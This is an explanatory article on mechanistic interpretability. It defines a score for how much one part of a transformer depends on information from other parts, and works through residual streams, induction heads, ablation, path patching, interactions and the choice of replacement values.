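# Measuring bridge dependence: how much one part of a transformer relies on information from its other parts

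## What it means for one part of a transformer to depend on another

Bridge dependence is the degree to which one part of a transformer relies on information computed by its other parts. The name is a descriptive label, not an established term. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current large language models. A part of a transformer may need only the input text to do its work, or it may need information that earlier parts have computed. Researchers can measure this dependence by removing that information and recording what changes. The measurement belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them.

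### Components and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. It first represents the token at each position as a vector, called an embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer has an attention block, which contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which contains many neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, while the MLP block works on each position separately. A component is a unit that an experimenter can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a whole layer.

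No component overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own and serves as the channel between layers. "Reading" from it and "writing" to it are shorthand for multiplying by learned matrices. Modern models also normalise the vector before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, which gives the pre-normalisation layer its name:

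$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'))$$

Here LN is the normalisation step. Unrolling these two lines through the whole stack shows that what reaches any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Suppose an experimenter picks out a set of components *S*, a sub-network. The sum that one of its members reads then falls into three pieces:

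$$x = e + \sum_{c \in S} o_c + \sum_{c \notin S} o_c$$

The first piece, *e*, is the embedding, and each *o* is the output of one earlier component. The last piece is the sub-network's external input, and any route by which it enters is a bridge. An attention head reads the streams of earlier positions as well as its own, so a bridge can start at an earlier token.

Normalisation complicates this split. In *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, Knittel and Pfister (2026) write a single neuron's input as a sum of contributions from upstream sources, divided by the standard deviation of the full stream, plus a constant. Removing one contribution changes that standard deviation, which rescales the others.

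A component also doesn't necessarily use every term in the sum. Each component reads the stream through a matrix that picks out some directions and suppresses others. The stream may have hundreds or tens of thousands of dimensions, while a head often works with about 64. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. A late component may therefore use almost none of the output it receives from earlier components.

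### A two-layer example

The standard illustration comes from the same work, which examined small transformers with attention heads and no MLP blocks. In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue sequences that have already occurred in the text, and named them induction heads. For example, if a model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared in a passage, then "ley" is a good prediction when "urs" appears again.

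An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position it can read. The match between query and key sets how much weight a position gets, and the head adds the weighted values to the current position's stream. Induction needs two such heads in sequence:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes down which token it found. The stream at the first "ley" now holds a record that "urs" came before.
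2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "urs" forms a query for that token. Its keys draw on the records, so the best match is the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of "ley" as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the induction head still computes queries, keys and values, spreads its attention over the text and adds an output to the stream. But its keys no longer contain the record of which token came before, so the head can't identify the first "ley" as the token to attend to. Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads they found as "totally reliant on a previous token head".

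If second-layer heads never used first-layer outputs, the second layer would only add more heads like those in the first. The post *formalizing composition* makes this argument for attention-only models in general, but adds that it fails for ordinary transformers because MLP blocks can move information between dimensions of the residual stream.

### Importance and dependence

A component's dependence on other components is how much its output or usefulness changes when an experimenter leaves it in place but withholds what the others wrote for it. This differs from its importance, which is how much worse the whole model performs without it. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) measured importance in translation models by replacing each component's output with zeros and recording the fall in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

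The previous-token head shows how dependence differs from importance. It is in the first layer and reads only embeddings, so its dependence on earlier components is zero by construction. Its importance can still be large, because induction fails without it. The induction head is both important and dependent. A component could also depend heavily on earlier outputs but matter very little, if nothing later used its output.

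The experiments in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a real two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of its heads behaved as induction heads, and every test example ended in a token for which induction tends to help. To measure how much these two heads mattered, the experimenters ran them on an unrelated text while the rest of the model received the correct text. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.160 to 0.213.

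The experimenters then measured dependence against that gap of 0.053. They gave the heads' queries, keys and values separate inputs, and passed on only the information from the correct text that they need according to the textbook account.

| What the induction heads still received from the correct text | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|
| Values: embeddings only | 90% |
| Keys: the previous-token head's record of the preceding token only | 79% |
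| Queries: embeddings only | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

The values barely needed the first layer. The queries did, although the textbook account has them formed from the embedding alone: half of the benefit vanished when the first layer's contribution to them came from another text. With all three restrictions in force, about two thirds of it was gone. When the experimenters let the queries and keys receive the full output of the previous-token head and of some other first-layer heads, which mostly attend to copies of the current token, the restored share rose to 91%. So the induction heads in this model do depend on the first layer, but through more bridges than the simple story allows. A single importance figure of 0.053 could not have revealed that. (The percentages are not true fractions, since a restriction can in principle restore more than 100% or less than nothing.)

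Dependence also varies between models that solve the same problem. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny transformers on sequences in which two names appear, one of them twice, and the correct answer is the name that appears once. A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly, even though its heads run in parallel and neither can depend on the other. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and in this model the second head did depend on the first. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%. The same subtraction reduced it by 93% for the values and 27% for the keys.

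A model guessing between the two names would still be right half the time, so the drop of 100% for the queries suggests that the subtraction steered the head towards the wrong name as well as depriving it of information. The score depends partly on what an experimenter puts in place of a missing input.

### Ablation, patching and edges

Ablation replaces a component's activation, the value it computes on a given input, with a value meant to carry no information about that input, such as zero or an average over many texts. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another chosen input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, patching an MLP activation from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

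Applying either operation to a component's output changes the input to every later component. Measuring one component's dependence on another requires a narrower intervention on an edge, the connection from one component's output to one later component. Because inputs are sums, an experimenter can change one term in one receiver's input and leave that term intact everywhere else. For example, ablating the previous-token head changes the final prediction as well as the input to every second-layer head, while cutting its edge to one induction head changes only that head's input.

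The direct effect is the change in the receiver when only the edge is altered. The total effect is the change in the receiver when the sender itself is altered and every component in between responds. The two effects are equal for the two heads in the induction example because no components lie between them, but they can differ greatly in deeper models. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) traces predictions backwards through a network with 144 attention heads. In its baseline model, a prediction drew on 53 components directly, and on 736 (1.6% of the model) once the trace had followed their sources back through six levels.

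### Why anyone wants the score

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as breaking a network down and studying "its parts in isolation", so that people can monitor, predict and modify what AI systems do. This only works if the parts keep their function in isolation. Someone who studied the induction head by itself would see it attend to the right position and copy the right token, but couldn't explain how it found that position.

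The same goes for removing or editing a part, but here what matters is how much the other components depend on that part. Deleting the previous-token head for some unrelated reason would also disable induction, because the induction head depends on its output. Editing that output could change the induction head's behaviour even if the induction head's own weights stay the same.

A dependence score also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the sub-network. On the textbook account, an induction head is highly dependent on its own, but has no external input when grouped with the previous-token head it relies on. The architecture doesn't make the right boundary obvious. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated features, and that some representations may span more than one layer. High dependence can therefore mean that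 the chosen sub-network is only part of a mechanism.

A network is modular if it has good boundaries between its parts, and the term has two senses. The first, structural modularity, means that connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looked for it in the weights of small image-trained networks using graph clustering, which splits a set of connected units into groups. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied clustering to pre-trained models and found highly enmeshed clusters.

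Functional modularity means that separate groups of units, or separate subspaces of the stream, carry out separate functions, so damaging one leaves the other's function intact. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found in a toy network that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. Functional modularity is also harder to measure than structural modularity, as the project page *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* notes in asking how one could establish quantitatively that a sub-network is independent. A dependence score is one possible way to do this.

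### Other names for the same quantity

Researchers measure this kind of reliance under several names. Elhage and colleagues call it composition, and distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition according to whether an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries, keys or values. Researchers who intervene on activations call it the direct effect of one layer or head on another. Knittel and Pfister use "inter-layer dependencies" and ask how few upstream outputs must be kept to preserve a neuron's activation when the rest are replaced with averages. The "dependency graph" in *Through the Looking Glass* starts from a prediction rather than a chosen part. The closest term in studies of modularity is conditional importance, which is what one group of units contributes after another is removed.

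These measures overlap but are not interchangeable. A composition score can be computed from the weights alone, whereas a direct effect is always specific to particular inputs.

The word "bridge" has another use in related work. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses "bridge nodes" for a set of attention channels and MLP neurons tested for their role in combining simpler tasks. At one training checkpoint, ablating the full set lowered accuracy on all five combined tasks but left accuracy on the simpler tasks at 99.5% or above. At other checkpoints, ablation had little or no effect on accuracy for some combined tasks. The experiment removes the bridge nodes and scores the model's answers, so it measures the nodes' importance.

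## Defining a dependence score

To measure dependence, an experimenter runs a model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the external input to the sub-network under study replaced. The score is the size of the resulting change, either in what the sub-network writes to the residual stream or in how well the model predicts.

### The output score

Let *u* be the external input to a sub-network *S*, and let *w* be the rest of what *S* reads: the token embedding plus the outputs of *S*'s own members. In the normal run, *S* reads *w* + *u*. The experimenter then swaps *u* for a replacement *u′* and divides the size of the resulting change by the size of the normal output:

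$$D_{\text{out}} = \frac{\lVert S(w+u) - S(w+u') \rVert}{\lVert S(w+u) \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Suppose *S* normally writes the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and writes (3, 1) after the swap. The change has length 3, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the swap made no difference.

This formula is a general template rather than the metric of any one paper. For a single component, *w* is the same in both runs. A sub-network that spans several layers needs more care, because its early members write something different once they lose their external input, and its later members read the result. The procedure is then:

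1. Run the model normally and record what every component writes.
2. Choose a replacement for the outputs of the outside components.
3. Recompute the members of *S* from the earliest layer to the latest. Each one reads the embedding, the new outputs of earlier members and the replacement.
4. Compare what the members write now with what they wrote in the normal run.

The replacement can be zero, an average over many texts or a value from another text. This choice matters most when the experimenter replaces nearly everything. In *Through the Looking Glass*, for instance, keeping only a chosen set of components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were set to zero, and in 3% when the rest were given values from other inputs.

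The output score can exceed 1. If *S*'s output reverses direction and keeps its length, the score is 2. The score can also be misleadingly low. For example, a neuron's output might always lie between 9 and 11, with all the variation in that range coming from its external input. Replacing that input with an average would change the output by about 10% at most, even though everything the neuron conveys about a particular text comes from outside. Dividing the change by the neuron's typical variation across texts, instead of by its full output, would avoid this.

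### The loss score

A large change in *S*'s output may not matter to the model, if later components ignore the part that changed. The loss score therefore uses the model's prediction error. It compares the harm from cutting *S*'s external input with the harm from removing *S* altogether:

$$D_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L_{\text{inputs cut}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{S\text{ removed}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

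Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.0, and removing *S* raises it by 0.5, to 3.5. If cutting only *S*'s external input raises the loss by 0.4, to 3.4, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Without that input, *S* still lowers the loss by 0.1 compared with removing *S*, which is a fifth of its usual contribution.

If the cut raises the loss to 3.7, the score is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The score can exceed 1 because a part with bad input can raise the loss more than removing that part would. For example, an induction head without information about earlier tokens still copies something, and copying the wrong token can do more harm than copying nothing.

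The percentages from the induction-head experiment described earlier measure how much of the gap was restored, so the loss score is one minus that fraction. When only the textbook inputs remained, the heads restored 35% of the gap, giving a loss score of 0.65 for removing everything else.

Something similar to the score of 1.4 happens in a real language model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and Adhikari's tiny transformers solved the same kind of task. Researchers usually measure performance by the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names (right minus wrong), where a logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token.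 Earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 26 heads with their outputs on a prompt containing unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was working, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated. This experiment doesn't isolate dependence, because ablating the circuit removes both its direct contribution to the answer and the information it sends to the other heads. But it does show that a group of components can turn from useful to harmful when the rest of the model changes.

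The loss score is unstable when *S* is unimportant. If removing *S* raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.01 and cutting its inputs raises it to 3.05, the score is 5, although both changes are tiny. Backup components that take over when *S* is removed can also shrink the denominator, which is the loss increase from removing *S*. The loss score is therefore hard to interpret unless *S*'s importance is reported alongside it.

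### What counts as external input

In both formulas, the experimenter must decide what belongs to *u*. The definitions above exclude the token embedding, so a first-layer head has a dependence of zero. If *u* included the embedding, cutting off *u* would remove everything that head reads, and the score would measure whether *S* needs any information about the text, which most components do. Excluding the embedding makes the score measure only how much *S* relies on what other components have computed.

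An embedding can also carry more than one kind of information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) discusses a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its attention heads uses the input embeddings only for each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so swapping in the embeddings of another text doesn't change the head's behaviour, and the connection looks useless. Replacing the embeddings with zeros removes the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that the experimenter must decide whether working out positions is part of the task.

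Information can also leave *S* and come back. Suppose *S* consists of an early head and a late head, with an MLP block outside *S* between them. The early head writes 2 to the stream, the MLP block doubles that 2 and writes 4, and another outside component writes 3. The late head reads the total, 9, and for simplicity outputs what it reads.

If *u* includes everything that outside components wrote, the cut leaves the late head with 2, and the score is 7/9, or 78%. If the experimenter treats the returning 4 as *S*'s own information, the cut leaves 6, and the score is 3/9, or 33%. The higher score is better for judging whether *S* could run by itself, and the lower score for judging how much *S* relies on information it did not produce.

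The lower figure is hard to compute for real MLP blocks because they mix their inputs. If the block had multiplied the early head's output by something from another component, no part of the result would come from *S* alone.

### Direct and total effects

An experimenter who wants to know which outside components *S* depends on has to examine them separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give exact definitions of the direct and total effects that such an experiment could measure. Let *Z* be the sender, *Y* the receiver and *M* every other component. In a normal run, *Z* has the value *z* and *M* has the value *m*. The experimenter changes *Z* to *z′*:

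$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z=z') - Y(Z=z)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z=z',\, M=m) - Y(Z=z)$$

Holding *M* at *m* in the second formula leaves the edge from *Z* as the only route to the receiver.

The total and direct effects can differ completely. In a toy case from McGrath and colleagues, a receiver reads the sum of the sender's output *x* and an intermediate component's output, which is always −*x*. If *x* is 5, the receiver reads 5 − 5 = 0. Setting the sender's output to zero also makes the intermediate component's output zero, so the receiver still reads 0 and the total effect is zero. But if the intermediate component's output is held at −5, the receiver reads −5, so the direct effect is as large as the sender's original output.

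McGrath and colleagues also compared the two effects in a trained model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The receiver was the logit of the model's preferred next token. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also damage later layers that use the missing output. They traced the discrepancy to later layers that changed their outputs in ways that counteracted the ablation. Early layers, in contrast, had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

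If an experimenter cuts all of *S*'s external input at once, the distinction between direct and total effects no longer matters for *S*'s input, because no outside component can respond to the cut and pass anything on to *S*. The distinction still matters for *S*'s output, because all later components can normally respond when that output changes, so the loss score measures a total effect on the prediction.

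Researchers also differ in what they hold fixed when they measure a direct effect. McGrath and colleagues fixed every other component and the scaling factor in the final normalisation step. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which identified the 26-head circuit, fixed the other attention heads but recomputed the MLP blocks and normalisation, so its direct effect from one head to another includes routes through MLP blocks. The two definitions could give the same pair of heads different scores.

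### Path patching

Path patching is a procedure for changing what travels along chosen routes while leaving the other routes alone. It first appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where it measured how one attention head affects another. It needs an original text, a new text, a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the model on the new text and record all activations.
2. Run it on the original text and record all activations.
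3. Run the original text again with every head held at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the new text. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original text one last time with the receiver set to that recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the prediction.

The researchers used this to find what feeds the induction heads in GPT-2 small. When the receiver was the keys of those heads, two senders stood out, and both mainly attend to the previous token. This agrees with the textbook account of induction. They found no significant effect on the queries, whereas the queries in the two-layer model described earlier relied heavily on the first layer.

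Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method from pairs of heads to any set of routes from input to output. They rewrite the model as a tree, in which a component has a separate copy for each route that passes through it. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, that each add to a residual stream:

$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

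The input *x* appears four times, once for each route. To test whether *f₁* depends on *f₀*, the experimenter replaces only the last *x*. With *x_r* for the original ("reference") input and *x_c* for the new ("counterfactual") one, the network computes:

$$x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big)$$

Suppose *f₀* doubles its input, *f₁* squares its input, *x_r* is 1 and *x_c* is 0. The normal output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Patching only the route from *f₀* to *f₁* gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and patching *f₀* everywhere gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. So *f₀* contributes 10 to the normal output, 8 through *f₁* and 2 directly.

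The same rewriting handles returning paths, since each one has its own copy of the input, which the experimenter can choose whether to patch. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues note often makes the full method intractable in practice.

To score a set of routes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues patch all the others and measure the average size of the change in the output, which they call the average unexplained effect. They divide this by the average change when every route under study carries information from the wrong text. One minus this ratio is the "proportion explained". It can fall below 0% for the same reason that a loss score can exceed 1.

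They applied this to the two induction heads of a model with the same number of layers and heads as in the earlier experiment. Here 0% means that a hypothesis is no better than claiming that the induction heads don't matter at all. They started from the textbook routes and then widened the set:

| Routes into the induction heads that carried the right text | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook routes only | 28.2% |
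| The relevant tokens, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| A window of up to three recent tokens as well | 55.2% |
| Extra routes for a head that also copies tokens likely to repeat | 73.5% |

In the separate results for queries, the proportion explained rose from 48.7% to 72.6% when the queries could receive the current token through first-layer heads as well as from its embedding. For values, the same change raised it from 64.1% to 86.2%. Much of the apparent dependence on the first layer was therefore dependence on a re-encoded copy of a token that the induction heads could already read directly. A dependence score measures reliance on one route, so a high score doesn't show that the information is unavailable elsewhere.

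A low score has a similar limitation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour that several identical components decide by majority vote. Any set of routes that contains a majority explains the output perfectly, so patching the minority doesn't change the output, even though the minority takes part in the computation. If *S* received such votes through its bridges, cutting a few bridges could give a score of zero even though *S* uses all of them.

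### Averaging over inputs

A score for one text is rarely interesting by itself, so experimenters combine many texts, which they can do in several ways. If they average the loss before taking the difference, improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute change on each token. This may be partly why they explain only 64.1% of the effect when the values read embeddings alone, while the earlier induction-head experiment, which compared average losses, restored 90%. The choice of text probably contributed too, because the earlier experiment used only examples in which induction tends to help.

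The order of division and averaging also matters. Suppose *S*'s normal output has size 10 on one text and 0.1 on another, and cutting its inputs changes these outputs by 1 and 0.2. Dividing the total change by the total output gives 1.2 / 10.1, or about 12%. Averaging the two ratios, 10% and 200%, gives 105%.

Miller and colleagues encountered this problem when they re-examined the IOI circuit. The original researchers had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, computed from averages over all prompts. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the result was substantially higher. The percentages varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands. They measure a circuit's faithfulness to the full model, but a dependence score is a similar ratio and can have the same problem.

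An average can also hide rare but complete dependence. If *S* works alone on 99 texts out of 100 but fails entirely without information from other parts on the last, the mean loss score could be about 0.01 while the maximum is 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum where rare failures matter. The maximum is harder to estimate, since a finite sample can miss the texts that would produce it.

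### Why single-edge scores do not add up

Measuring each bridge separately and adding up the results can be misleading because inputs can cancel each other out. Suppose a sub-network outputs ReLU(3 + *A* + *B*), where *A* and *B* are external inputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let *A* be 2 and *B* be −2, and let removing an input mean setting it to zero.

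| Inputs removed | Output | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| *A* | 1 | 67% |
| *B* | 5 | 67% |
| Both | 3 | 0% |

Each input looks essential when the experimenter removes it alone, but removing both has no effect. Adding the single scores would give 133% for a sub-network whose output doesn't change when it loses all of its external input.

The scores fail to add up in this case because they record only the sizes of the effects. Removing *A* lowers the output by 2 and removing *B* raises it by 2, so the signed effects add up to the correct total of zero. But keeping the signs doesn't work in general. If the constant is 1 instead of 3, the normal output is 1. Removing *A* gives ReLU(−1) = 0, a fall of 1, and removing *B* gives 3, a rise of 2. The signed effects add up to a rise of 1, yet removing both inputs leaves the output unchanged at 1.

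The missing amount is an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an exact formula for it. Let *Y*(∅) be the normal output and *Y*(*C*) the output after patching a set of components *C*:

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \big[Y(\varnothing) - Y(M)\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

The first sum adds the effects of patching each component alone. The second adds a correction, xINT, for each group *T* of two or more components. For a pair, the correction is the joint effect minus the two single effects. In the example with the constant 1, the correction is 0 − 1 − (−2) = 1.

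Ten components have 1,013 such groups, so measuring them all is impractical. A single run that cuts all ten inputs gives their combined effect, which is why the output and loss scores replace the whole of *u* at once. Measurements on single bridges still help show where information enters, but they can't substitute for the joint cut.

Comparisons between sub-networks also need to account for the number of bridges, since *S* may have two in one case and two hundred in another. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), which treats mapping component effects as a measurement problem, warns that an intervention on many components can look stronger simply because it changes more of them. It proposes holding the overall size of the intervention constant.

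### Interactions as evidence of dependence

Interactions make scores harder to compute, but they also carry information about dependence. For two components, the correction xINT equals the change in one component's effect when the other is removed. A negative value means each is less effective without the other, as we would expect if one passes information to the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit. Some of its heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and the S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had a negative interaction, from −0.004 to −0.503. Components that can stand in for each other tend to have a positive interaction, because each matters more when the other is missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating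 the circuit's three main output heads together with their eight backups does 1.9 times the summed damage of the individual ablations.

Gong and colleagues also show how to add up all the interactions between one component and a set *R* without listing them. They ablate the component twice, once with *R* present and once with *R* removed, and take the difference between the two effects. They prove that this difference equals the sum of the interactions between the component and every subset of *R*.

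The loss score similarly compares how useful *S* is with and without its external input. It withholds that input only from *S*, which is a narrower intervention than removing *R*'s output from the entire model.

Patching one component also involves an interaction, because the rest of the model is still processing one of two different texts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish two procedures. Noising runs the model on the clean text and patches in one component's activation from a corrupted text. Denoising runs the corrupted text and restores that component's clean activation. Let *Y*(*a*) be the output on the clean text and *Y*(*a′*) the output on the corrupted one, and let the second entry in the brackets show where the component's activation comes from. The noising effect exceeds the denoising effect by:

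$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

This term is zero if everything after the component is linear, and small if the two texts produce similar activations. When the texts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two procedures ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On IOI prompts with unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

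Noising ranked all nine heads that detect or help to detect the repeated name among the 26 most important heads. Denoising gave them effects close to zero, because restoring one of them does little while the heads that would use its output are still processing the corrupted text. A dependence score withholds only what *S* receives, so it would miss that these heads rely on later components to be useful.

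Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. Researchers use such models to test their methods, so a scoring method that works well in those tests could still fail on trained models.

### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways of testing the same thing. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that they measure different quantities, even in a model so simple that components never interact. In this model, several components add their outputs to a residual stream, and the sign of a single number, the readout, determines the answer:

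$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x)$$

Here *αᵢ*(*x*) is how active component *i* is on text *x*, *βᵢ* is how strongly the readout responds to it, and *s₀* collects everything else. Take two texts, a donor *A* and a receiver *B*, with a positive readout on *A* and a negative one on *B*. Patching component *i* from *A* into *B* changes *B*'s readout by

$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big),$$

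while ablating the component changes it by

$$-\beta_i\, \alpha_i(B).$$

Patching therefore depends on the contrast between the two texts, while ablation depends on the component's level on the receiving text. Khemais shows that neither quantity limits the size of the other.

Suppose *B*'s readout is −1 and there are three identical components, each with *β* = 1, an activity of 1 on *A* and an activity of −0.5 on *B*. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, so the readout becomes 0.5 and the answer flips. Ablating any one adds 0.5, so the readout becomes −0.5 and the answer stays the same. An experimenter would therefore call each component decisive after only patching, but dispensable after only ablating single components. Ablating all three together adds 1.5 and flips the answer.

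Patching and ablation can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a component has an activity of 4 on both texts, patching changes nothing, while ablation shifts the readout by 4. A bridge that carries a large but constant signal would therefore have zero dependence by patching and high dependence by ablation.

In this simple model, patching and ablation both replace the activity with some value *α′*, which changes the readout by *βᵢ*(*α′* − *αᵢ*(*B*)). Patching sets *α′* to the donor's activity, and ablation sets it to zero. The disagreement comes from this choice of *α′*. Khemais ablates by editing weights, while most experimenters replace activations, but he proves that the two methods give identical results when only one component is involved.

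He also found the disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Some prompts gave the model the correct key, and others gave it a disguised key that it had to decode. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP block from one kind of prompt into the other flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but 57% of the answers were still correct when the same block was ablated.

Trained networks also depart from the additive model because an attention head's output changes the input to the MLP block in its own layer. In another network trained on the same task, ablating one head made the model misread 93% of the prompts with a plain key, though it still answered 96% of those with a disguised key correctly. With the MLP block in the same layer also ablated, the model answered 99.7% of the plain prompts correctly but misread 97.7% of the disguised ones. A test on plain prompts alone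 would have shown almost no harm from ablating both.

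## What to put in place of the missing input

The definition of any dependence score includes what replaces the external input, and this choice can matter a lot. In an invented example, a sub-network *S* helps a model choose between a singular and a plural verb, and nine texts in ten have a singular subject. The external input to *S* is 4 if the subject is singular and 6 if it is plural. *S* subtracts 5 and multiplies the result by 5, so it outputs a logit of −5 or +5 in favour of the plural, and the model gives the correct verb form a probability of 99.3%.

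| Replacement for the external input | What *S* receives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | The correct number, 4 or 6 | 0.01 |
| Optimal constant | 4.56 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 0.42 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1 | The correct number plus noise | 0.50 |
| Resampled from a random text | 4 nine times in ten, otherwise 6 | 0.91 |
| Zero | 0 | 2.50 |
| Counterfactual | The wrong number, 4 or 6 | 5.01 |

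The best possible loss using only the frequency of singular subjects is 0.33, so removing the information by itself raises the loss by about 0.32. Any further increase arises because the replacement gives *S* false information.

### Six kinds of replacement

Zero ablation removes everything the bridge supplies, including whatever is the same for every text. In the example, *S* works with numbers around 5, so a zero has the same effect as overwhelming evidence for a singular subject. The score measures whether *S* needs the connection at all. Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros if researchers want an IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name in the first place, and using mean values if they take that for granted.

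Zero is a natural stand-in for missing information only in a model that has learned to treat it that way. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) give the example of models trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. They note that dropout also encourages components to duplicate each other's work, which makes a model harder to break down into separate parts. In other models, zeros can produce erratic results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, used zero ablation to check its mean ablation results and found zero ablation harsher and more variable.

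Mean ablation removes only what varies across a set of texts, so the score measures how much *S* relies on that variation. The average may be a value that *S* never receives in practice, such as 4.2 in the example, and it depends on which texts are averaged. When Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts, the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily. Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position but pooled the later positions, because the longest prompt in a dataset may be the only one that reaches the final position, and the mean there would then be that prompt's own activation.

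*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation as a test of circuits. It argues that implausible activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so a circuit that passes the test probably did not pass by accident. In a dependence score, though, this harm makes *S* look more dependent than it is.

Adding noise removes only some of the information in the original value, and the score measures sensitivity to a disturbance of a chosen size. Li and Janson tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by disrupting the words that name the subject of a fact, such as "Eiffel Tower". Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%, which suggests that the noise left some usable information. A related method replaces the original with a random value drawn using the usual mean and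 standard deviation. This removes all information about the text, but drawing each dimension separately ignores how the dimensions normally vary together.

Resampling replaces the external input with the one from another text, chosen at random. Each replacement value has a realistic size but describes the wrong text, and in the example it gives *S* the wrong number 18% of the time. The score therefore measures the harm from unrelated information as well as from missing information.

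Counterfactual ablation patches from a text that differs in one chosen respect, such as the same sentence with a plural subject. This changes that one fact and preserves everything the two texts share, so the score measures whether the bridge carries that fact. Someone has to construct suitable pairs of texts for each task, usually with matching tokens at nearly every position. Li and Janson note that this may be impossible for more general behaviours.

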